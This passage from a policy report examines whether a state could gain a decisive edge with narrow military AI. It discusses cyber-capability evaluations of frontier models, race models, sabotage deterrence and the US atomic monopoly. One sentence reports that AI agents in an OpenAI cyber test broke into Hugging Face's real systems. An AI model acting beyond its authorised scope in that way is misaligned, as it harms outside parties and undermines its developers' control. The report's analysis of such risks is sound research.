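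A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the older one, though ten attempts each is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18 percent of the time by luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before.

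General improvements matter so much in long attacks because small gains in reliability add up over many steps. If each of the 32 steps succeeded or failed independently, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10. Real steps are not independent, and a model can retry some of them, but small gains still add up over a long task, and would do so equally in a research project.

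AISI warns that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. The results are therefore better evidence of which kind of AI is best at hacking than of whether it could disable a nuclear command system.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models have since beaten that trend. For software work in general, data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. These similar rates are consistent with both skills having the same source. However, both involve programming, which AI companies have worked hard to improve, so the comparison provides little evidence about other mental work.

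### Did Anthropic train it to hack after all?

A developer who trains language models questions Anthropic's explanation in a blog post, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026). He suspects that Mythos was the first model to receive serious training in cyberattack and defence, though he calls the idea highly speculative and has no inside information. He bases it on the model's results, which improved enormously in cybersecurity, substantially in programming and less in most other areas. In his experience, a sudden leap in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

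He has in mind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks which attempts worked, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Cyberattacks suit this method very well because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than inventing one.

Anthropic, unlike the blogger, knows how it trained the model, but outsiders cannot check its statement, and the word "explicitly" could leave room for training on closely related tasks such as fixing security bugs. The independent evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the leap it shows could come from special training or from a better general model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible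 range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits already known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding new ones, because companies had also begun to spend far more on the search.

Even if the blogger is right, the weapon is not narrow. He thinks the model's existing programming skills got the training started, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to reinforce its successes. In that case, a developer could not easily build the hacking ability without a general-purpose model, though it could have such a model and choose not to teach it hacking.

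*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* does offer some support for the scenario. It predicts that existing open models, which are smaller and which anyone can download, could reach a similar level within about a year if someone gave them the right training. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models can already recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is only the first part of an attack. If the prediction is right, a country could train a medium-sized model intensively for cyberwar and stop well short of general AI, but its rivals could do the same.

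### OpenAI's Astra

A few months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) similarly announced that the company's forthcoming model Astra had made significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level defined in its internal safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

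On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at this level. In expert tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Those are harder targets than AISI's undefended networks, although OpenAI was assessing its own product. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the same model, GPT-6 Astra, as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed, so its most dangerous model for hacking was also its best general-purpose model.

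OpenAI separates the two by controlling access. Most users get a version that should refuse harmful requests, and at first only a small group of testers can use the model's most advanced cyber skills. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. A state could do the reverse and let its soldiers use a model only for hacking. The model would still have all its other abilities, and so would any copy a spy stole.

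The state could also use the general-purpose model to train a smaller, specialised one and then delete the original. This might be the most practical way to end up with only a narrow weapon. But the state would have to build the general-purpose model first, and its researchers would still know how to build another.

The weapon itself can be hard to control. In 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI therefore plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development and after release.

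### Do other abilities come along too?

Pruet and colleagues expect general models to change international security more than specialised models will. They point out that broad technologies have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, which ships used to determine their longitude, was a commercial invention, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

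They also observe that the leading models' abilities have tended to improve together. A new model that is much better at mathematics is usually better at programming and writing too. If that continues, whoever first reaches one important threshold will also be first to reach many others. A leader with a decisive cyberweapon would then probably be closer to general AI than anyone else, and would have more to give up by stopping.

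This evidence has limits. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in presenting them as important. The pattern also comes from companies that want their models to be good at everything, and it may not hold for a government that cares about one task. Pruet and colleagues themselves allow for "spiky AI" that is extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity.

Spiky AI is probably the best remaining hope for someone who wants the weapon without general AI. But the models that have shown this skill most clearly so far are general-purpose models. Anthropic says Mythos Preview performs strongly across the board, and Astra was OpenAI's flagship.

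A leader could still try to stop after building a model that is good enough at hacking but before building one that can do most mental work. The time between the two may be short. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the software tasks that models can complete grows tenfold in about 14 months, which would take it from two days' work to a month's. The trend may not last, and AI may improve more slowly at many other kinds of mental work than at programming, but a government could easily take 14 months to determine whether its new weapon works.

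### Which military uses are still narrow?

Public information about military systems is patchy, and many of them combine several kinds of AI. The table gives a rough picture for 2026.

| Military use | What does the work | Could a leader manage without a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising launchers and vehicles in pictures | Image recognition | Yes |
| Guiding a drone in its last seconds | A small image-recognition program on board | Yes |
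| Picking out submarines from noise | Specialised signal processing | Yes, but better sensors would take research |
| Tracking incoming missiles | Specialised software | Yes |
| Translating and summarising intelligence | Increasingly language models | Only with less flexible tools |
| Ranking targets and planning strikes | Specialised software combined with language models | Partly |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | General-purpose models at the highest level | Probably not, if rivals use them |
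| Designing new weapons and sensors | People, with help from both kinds of AI | Yes, but without a great acceleration |

The uses that remain narrow mostly involve recognising or following a physical object. The task changes little from day to day, the program often has to run on a small computer, and a split-second mistake can waste the weapon. A general-purpose model would be slow and expensive for this work and would add little.

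Language models have taken over more of the work that involves reading, writing or deciding what to do next, as in the American targeting system used in Iran.

Codebreaking, the original example of a decisive narrow machine, has partly become a task for general AI too. Turing's bombe could search through Enigma's settings, but no computer can search through the possible keys of a good modern cipher, so spies often steal the keys or exploit a flaw in the software that uses them. An agency that wanted to repeat Bletchley Park's success today would probably start with a general-purpose model.

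## How would rivals react while one country pulled ahead?

A country that builds its weapons from a general-purpose model looks to its rivals much like one racing for general AI. They see large data centres, secrecy and rapid progress, but cannot tell where the country intends to stop. Research on races to general AI is therefore a reasonable starting point, although almost none of it considers a leader that wants only a narrow advantage.

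### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" and concluded that the United States must have it before China does. He also argued that a healthy lead would improve safety, because the leading country could slow down at the critical moment, spend the time on keeping its AI under control, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

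Others reached similar conclusions that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" with AI. A commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended developing general AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of this argument and ask what else follows from them. If superintelligence really gives a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival and attack before it is finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each has a catch:

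- Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against.
- It might keep the project secret, but the data centres, power supply and supply chains would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety.

A rival that can steal the leading country's research can keep up without using force. Better security against spies therefore gives the rival more reason to use it.

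Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too fast for anyone to copy, and that methods of control are most likely to fail when progress is that fast. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country and could end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

Rendall and colleagues reply directly to Aschenbrenner. They think he assumed that China would not start a war to stop the project, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost, and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. On the last point, they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

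These objections are strong against anyone who believes superintelligence is both decisive and close. A supporter of racing can still answer that China will build it anyway, so restraint would only give China the advantage. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a rational government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If that government fears Chinese domination as much as extinction, it will go ahead. Whether restraint makes sense therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do, which researchers have studied with two formal models.

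### A model of safety and speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2016. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calls it foundational.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

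A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), capped at 1. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the most able team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by e, also capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means a team with no ability could just catch the most able team by dropping every precaution.

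| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A team with many competitors is less likely to win at any given speed, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. A team that hates its rivals will accept more danger to keep them from winning. The risk falls when skill matters more. If μ is 2 instead of 1, differences in ability matter more than recklessness, and two bitter enemies that know nothing about their abilities take no risk.

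More surprisingly, information about a rival can make a team less careful. In the model, a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its rival doesn't have that reason to cut them. This seems to count against competing countries revealing how capable they are. The model doesn't show whether they should let each other check that they are keeping promises, because it contains no promises.

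Abraham and colleagues note that the model also leaves out why countries invest in the race at all. Their own model starts with the decision to invest.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

In the RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets general AI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff of B because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the danger of an uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

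Accelerating while the other country holds back raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The result depends on which of these is larger:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.
- If c is greater, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither gains by breaking it, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

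For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of being first. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table shows the payoffs for a cost of 10, which produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 40, which produces a coordination game.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 40 |
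|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 40 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

In the coordination game, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the loss. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 50 percent. If the loss is 80, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

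Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

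The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues allow for both games and leave open which one the United States and China are in. Katzke and Futerman believe the dangers are large enough to settle the question. But governments respond to the danger they perceive, and a leader who thinks uncontrolled AI is science fiction will act as if c were close to zero.

The RAND model also favours racing more than it might otherwise, because it assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has started, joining in adds no danger, so mutual acceleration remains stable however great the danger becomes. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country might sensibly hold back even while its rival races. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

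### What changes when the prize is narrow?

Neither model covers a race for narrow military AI, so what follows is inference. A narrow race removes one part of c, because a program that finds missile launchers can't escape human control and take over the world. The lower c reduces that danger but also makes racing more attractive. If the advantage is still worth a great deal, the two countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

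Narrow AI also affects the race for general AI. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and general AI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from their progress, and restraint is easier to sustain if those returns are better at the baseline pace than under acceleration. Military AI could easily make restraint harder, because a country that accelerates gets better weapons even before general AI arrives.

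The effect can be large. In the earlier example, a single-round race becomes a coordination game once c exceeds 20. In a longer race, general AI might have a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and a country accelerating alone might gain weapons worth 3 extra points every round until general AI arrives. If both countries commit to a pace in advance, restraint is then stable only if c exceeds 47. Three points is small compared with the prize of 100, but the country expects to collect them for nine rounds, which adds 27 to the threshold.

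Arms control would also be harder for narrow military AI than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman use a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which holds that treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is not yet built deeply into a country's economy and armed forces. A superintelligence project may meet both conditions, since it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody depends on it yet. Military image recognition is already widespread, and it is hard to identify because it runs on ordinary computers and resembles civilian software. An inspector who studied it closely would also learn how the weapons work.

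Katzke and Futerman consider a treaty on all AI infeasible and suggest separate agreements for drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that could design biological weapons. The leading country could therefore honour an agreement on superintelligence and still frighten its rivals with narrow systems.

### Copying, and gambling on general AI

A rival that falls behind will probably try to copy the leader first, since copying is cheaper and less dangerous than the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI companies can protect their models from a superpower's spies. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so excluding them would drive away much of the talent. Securing the research against such spies could also take years.

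If the rival copied the leader's best cyberweapon, it might get closer to general AI, because it would have to steal or rebuild a general-purpose model. By succeeding, the leader would then have spread the technology it meant to stop. Copying a launcher-recognition program would not bring the rival much closer.

If copying fails, the rival may gamble on general AI to close the gap. Suppose its government values continued independence at 100, foreign domination at 20 and an uncontrolled general AI at 0. If it rushes to build general AI and fails, the leader dominates it anyway, so it loses little by trying. The gamble makes sense if the government thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of controlling the AI, which means it would accept a risk of disaster of up to 80 percent.

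A government that expected to keep its independence, and valued its present position at 90, would accept the risk only if it had more than a 90 percent chance of controlling the AI. The threat of domination therefore raises the risk a government will accept from 10 percent to 80 percent, even though the AI is no safer.

The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores both the cost of the project and any punishment by the leading country. No source tests whether rivals would react this way to a narrow advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues do expect a similar reaction in a race for superintelligence, where officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if falling behind seemed unbearable. By comparison, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of three in a million that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

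The rival may be unable to take such a gamble. It would need chips, researchers and time, and a country losing the military AI race may be short of all three. The leader might also discover the project and destroy it. The danger is greatest when the rival is well behind in deployed weapons but close to the leader in general-purpose models, because it then has a strong motive and the means.

The leader can also make the gamble less tempting by demanding less. If the rival valued its position after accepting the leader's terms at 70 instead of 20, it would accept a risk of at most 30 percent. A leader that wants only to prevent general AI therefore has a strong reason to leave its rivals' governments, borders and economies alone, and to convince them that it will.

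### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival could stop the leader's project instead of building its own general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, no country makes an aggressive bid for a strategic monopoly because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have a reason to do so whether or not they expected that country to keep control of its AI, since they would be at the mercy of either the country or the AI.

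The methods form a ladder of increasing severity:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing, for example by reading its staff's messages.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

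Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation, because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting one. Building underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could attack during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that countries make the escalation ladder clear in advance, put data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would reveal fewer secrets than a visit by human experts.

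MAIM could delay superintelligence without any country first winning dominance, but critics doubt that the threat is credible enough to work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Most leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may not believe in it. Rendall and colleagues concede that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, but by then there might be little time left to act.

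Secrecy also makes it harder to deter rivals through sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government can't be deterred by sabotage it never notices. It might also blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure and retaliate.

AI projects may also become harder to target. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Rivals would then have no small set of data centres to threaten under MAIM, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades.

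That problem already exists for narrow AI, because a government could hide a military project that needed as little computing power as AlphaFold in an ordinary building. A rival would be more likely to succeed by attacking the satellites, underwater sensors and drone factories that the software depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage countries to adopt AI-enabled weapons and manufacture drones, and reserve the threat of sabotage for bids for monopoly. Building a system that could find every submarine in the ocean would be such a bid, but it might happen through many separate improvements, none of which a rival would think worth a war.

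### Striking first

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may decide to fight while it still has one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI, in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. They think a rival might choose a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the leader would not answer with nuclear weapons. Players in a game don't have to live with the consequences, so the results are weak evidence about real governments.

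War may be more likely to start through miscalculation than through a deliberate gamble. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can count planes and missiles but can't count AI in the same way, so both sides may enter a war expecting to win. One side may also have secretly hacked the other's systems, leaving the victim to make threats with weapons it doesn't know are disabled.

The rival could try to protect its deterrent by letting a machine decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automatic launch would make a surprise attack on the leadership less useful, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war before anyone could question it. This reaction is especially plausible when the leading country's advantage is in narrow AI, because the launch system needs no general intelligence and the rival could adopt it quickly.

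### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Rivals are less likely to react in any of these ways if they believe the leader will not use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could ease this fear of destruction, which it calls the fear of being "trampled". The paper is about general AI, but a country leading in narrow military AI would have a similar problem making its promises believable.

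Any promise would be hard to rely on for two reasons. A decisive advantage would reduce the penalties for breaking it, since other countries could do little in response. Leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once dominance is within reach, so even a sincere promise from today's president is weak evidence of what a successor would do with much greater power.

Patell and Guest therefore look for signals that cost more to an aggressive government than to a restrained one:

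- **Public promises** put a government's reputation at stake. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.
- **Money spent now, or committed for the future regardless of what happens**, proves little. An aggressive government would gladly pay to avoid an attack while it finished building its advantage.
- **Deposits that the government forfeits if it attacks** are more promising, because they make aggression itself more expensive. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.
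- **Built-in limits** would make aggression difficult or impossible. One idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack.

The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from world domination, and a dominant country might take it back by force. Limits on AI systems are hard to verify because the leader would have to prove both that its known systems comply and that it has no secret systems. Narrow systems may be somewhat easier to verify, since a program that only tracks incoming missiles has no hidden ability to design weapons. But a missile shield also protects a country that strikes first, so a rival can be frightened even by a system that really is only defensive.

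Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no new technology. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions about first strikes and covert operations. The government could ban the exemptions that let the Pentagon tell only a handful of legislators about its most secret weapons programmes. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. None of these measures would be convincing alone, and some might alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that a new weapon is close.

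Even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, however. A rival will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would then use it to trample others. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, it sees a one-in-eight chance of being trampled. Signals that halve only the third probability lower the overall chance to one in sixteen.

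Reassuring rivals is harder in this report's scenario because the leader does intend to use its advantage. It has to force them to give up general AI while promising to force nothing else on them. Patell and Guest do not discuss this case. The leader's promise would probably be more believable if it accepted the same inspections of its own laboratories as its rivals, since a country that wanted general AI for itself would lose something by accepting them.

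### What is China trying to do?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

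China's public behaviour is limited evidence of what its secretive government wants, and China could change course quickly. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that it may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Chinese military researchers tend to see American companies as part of the American state. Patell and Guest cite a study showing that these researchers repeatedly linked the achievements of DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, to American national power. Beijing could therefore feel threatened by a company's success even if Washington had no plan to exploit it.

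China's reaction to a rival's lead in narrow military AI may depend more on its nuclear policy than on its plans for superintelligence. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although its recent build-up has led some observers to doubt this. AI that could find China's submarines and mobile launchers would threaten the ability to retaliate on which that policy depends, whether or not anyone was close to general AI.

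In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Patell and Guest explain that private assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but regular meetings let each side notice when the other is becoming alarmed and give them a place to negotiate commitments that are harder to break. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other proposals fail, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. A country could similarly share safety methods without revealing how to build a more powerful model. Methods for finding missile launchers would be much harder to share, and they are what a country would most want to know about if its rival led in narrow military AI.

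## Would the leader recognise a decisive advantage, and would it use it?

Even if rivals failed to stop the leader, it would have to realise that it had won and act before its advantage faded. The best historical test is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to August 1949. The United States also had by far the largest economy in the world, while the Soviet Union was rebuilding after losing more than 20 million people. Yet the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb.

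### How strong was the United States?

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The table gives the number of bombs from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, next to the higher numbers from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Pentagon's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) refers readers to the department's figures for this period. The last column shows when American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

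| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | No estimate yet |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The same, five days before the Soviet test |

In September 1945, American air force planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. In April 1947, the United States probably had parts for about seven and had not fully assembled any of them. By the department's count, the stockpile reached the minimum only in 1949, the year the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, and passed the ideal number in 1952.

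Delivering the bombs was difficult too. According to the military news site Sandboxx, American bombers could reach Moscow only from airfields in Britain or further east. The long-range B-36 arrived in 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) considers American atomic power before 1950 largely a paper tiger. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

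Few Americans knew any of this. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He was the main author of the law governing atomic energy, but he said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

### Why did the Soviet bomb come as a surprise?

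American estimates of the Soviet programme became more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1949. Analysts based them mainly on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had taken control of most of the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own.

The analysts had evidence that this was wrong. In early 1947, an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. American analysts noticed that this did not fit their estimate of the Soviet ore supply, but they trusted the estimate. The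 Soviets were already mining usable low-grade deposits in the Urals.

Steury adds that the analysts used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. They did not allow enough for the help the Soviets got from spies, captured German scientists and knowing that a bomb was possible. None of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

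The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test, although the United States had not yet completed its detection system, according to the National Security Archive. The White House announced the discovery on 23 September. The announcement apparently shocked Soviet leaders, who, according to History News Network, had not known that the Americans could detect a test.

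The mistake affected how long the United States thought it could wait. The American stockpile held somewhere between 50 and 170 bombs at the time of the first Soviet test, but would have held around 1,000 if the test had come in mid-1953.

### Calls for war, and Truman's reluctance

Some Americans did want to use the monopoly while it lasted. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, but many leaders were cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the atomic bomb project, was more direct, writing soon after the war that a completely realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control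 of atomic energy. Both men wanted to use a temporary advantage to impose a stop, much as in Turchin's plan.

President Truman did not want to use the bomb again. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* how Truman kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission. In July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviets blockaded West Berlin, the heads of the armed forces unanimously asked him to transfer the bombs to the military. Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He refused their request two days later.

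The US government had no official policy on whether it would use atomic bombs in a war, or who could order their use, until September 1948, more than three years after Hiroshima. The document it then adopted, NSC-30, left the decision to the president. The US monopoly on atomic bombs ended eleven months later, when the Soviet Union tested its first one.

Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the atomic bomb, but that they should not doubt he would if necessary. The United States also sent bombers to Britain during the blockade as an implied threat, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for another ten months.

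### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to stop the spread of the bomb by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, from uranium mining onwards. Violators would face automatic punishment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its entire stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

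An earlier American report, by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had deliberately left out enforcement and the great powers' veto in the Security Council. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Baruch added specific penalties and insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before agreeing on inspections.

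The commission voted ten to nothing for Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Peter Kihss's news report of 30 December 1946. But the plan needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A history by the Department of Energy calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check what the Soviets were doing. The veto mattered so much to the Soviet government because the United States and countries friendly to it had a majority in the United Nations.

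Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and he might have rejected any plan that left him without one. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected the American nuclear monopoly to bring great geopolitical benefits, but he did not foresee that Stalin would interpret the attack on Japan as a move against the Soviet Union.

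A country that led in narrow military AI would face the same problem of who goes first, because it would be asking rivals to open their laboratories while it kept the weapons that frightened them. It could offer to give up those weapons later, but software is easy to copy, so rivals could hardly verify that it had deleted every copy.

### Could the monopoly have been decisive?

Nobody can know what would have happened if the United States had used its first atomic bombs ruthlessly. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's chapter summary, one reader suggested that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have led it to overrun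 the rest of Europe.

The numbers support the sceptic's view, at least for the first two or three years. But the stockpile was small partly because the government had let production slow after the war, and a president who intended to attack could have built it up faster. He would still have needed enough bases, crews and target information, and an American public willing to start another war straight after the last one.

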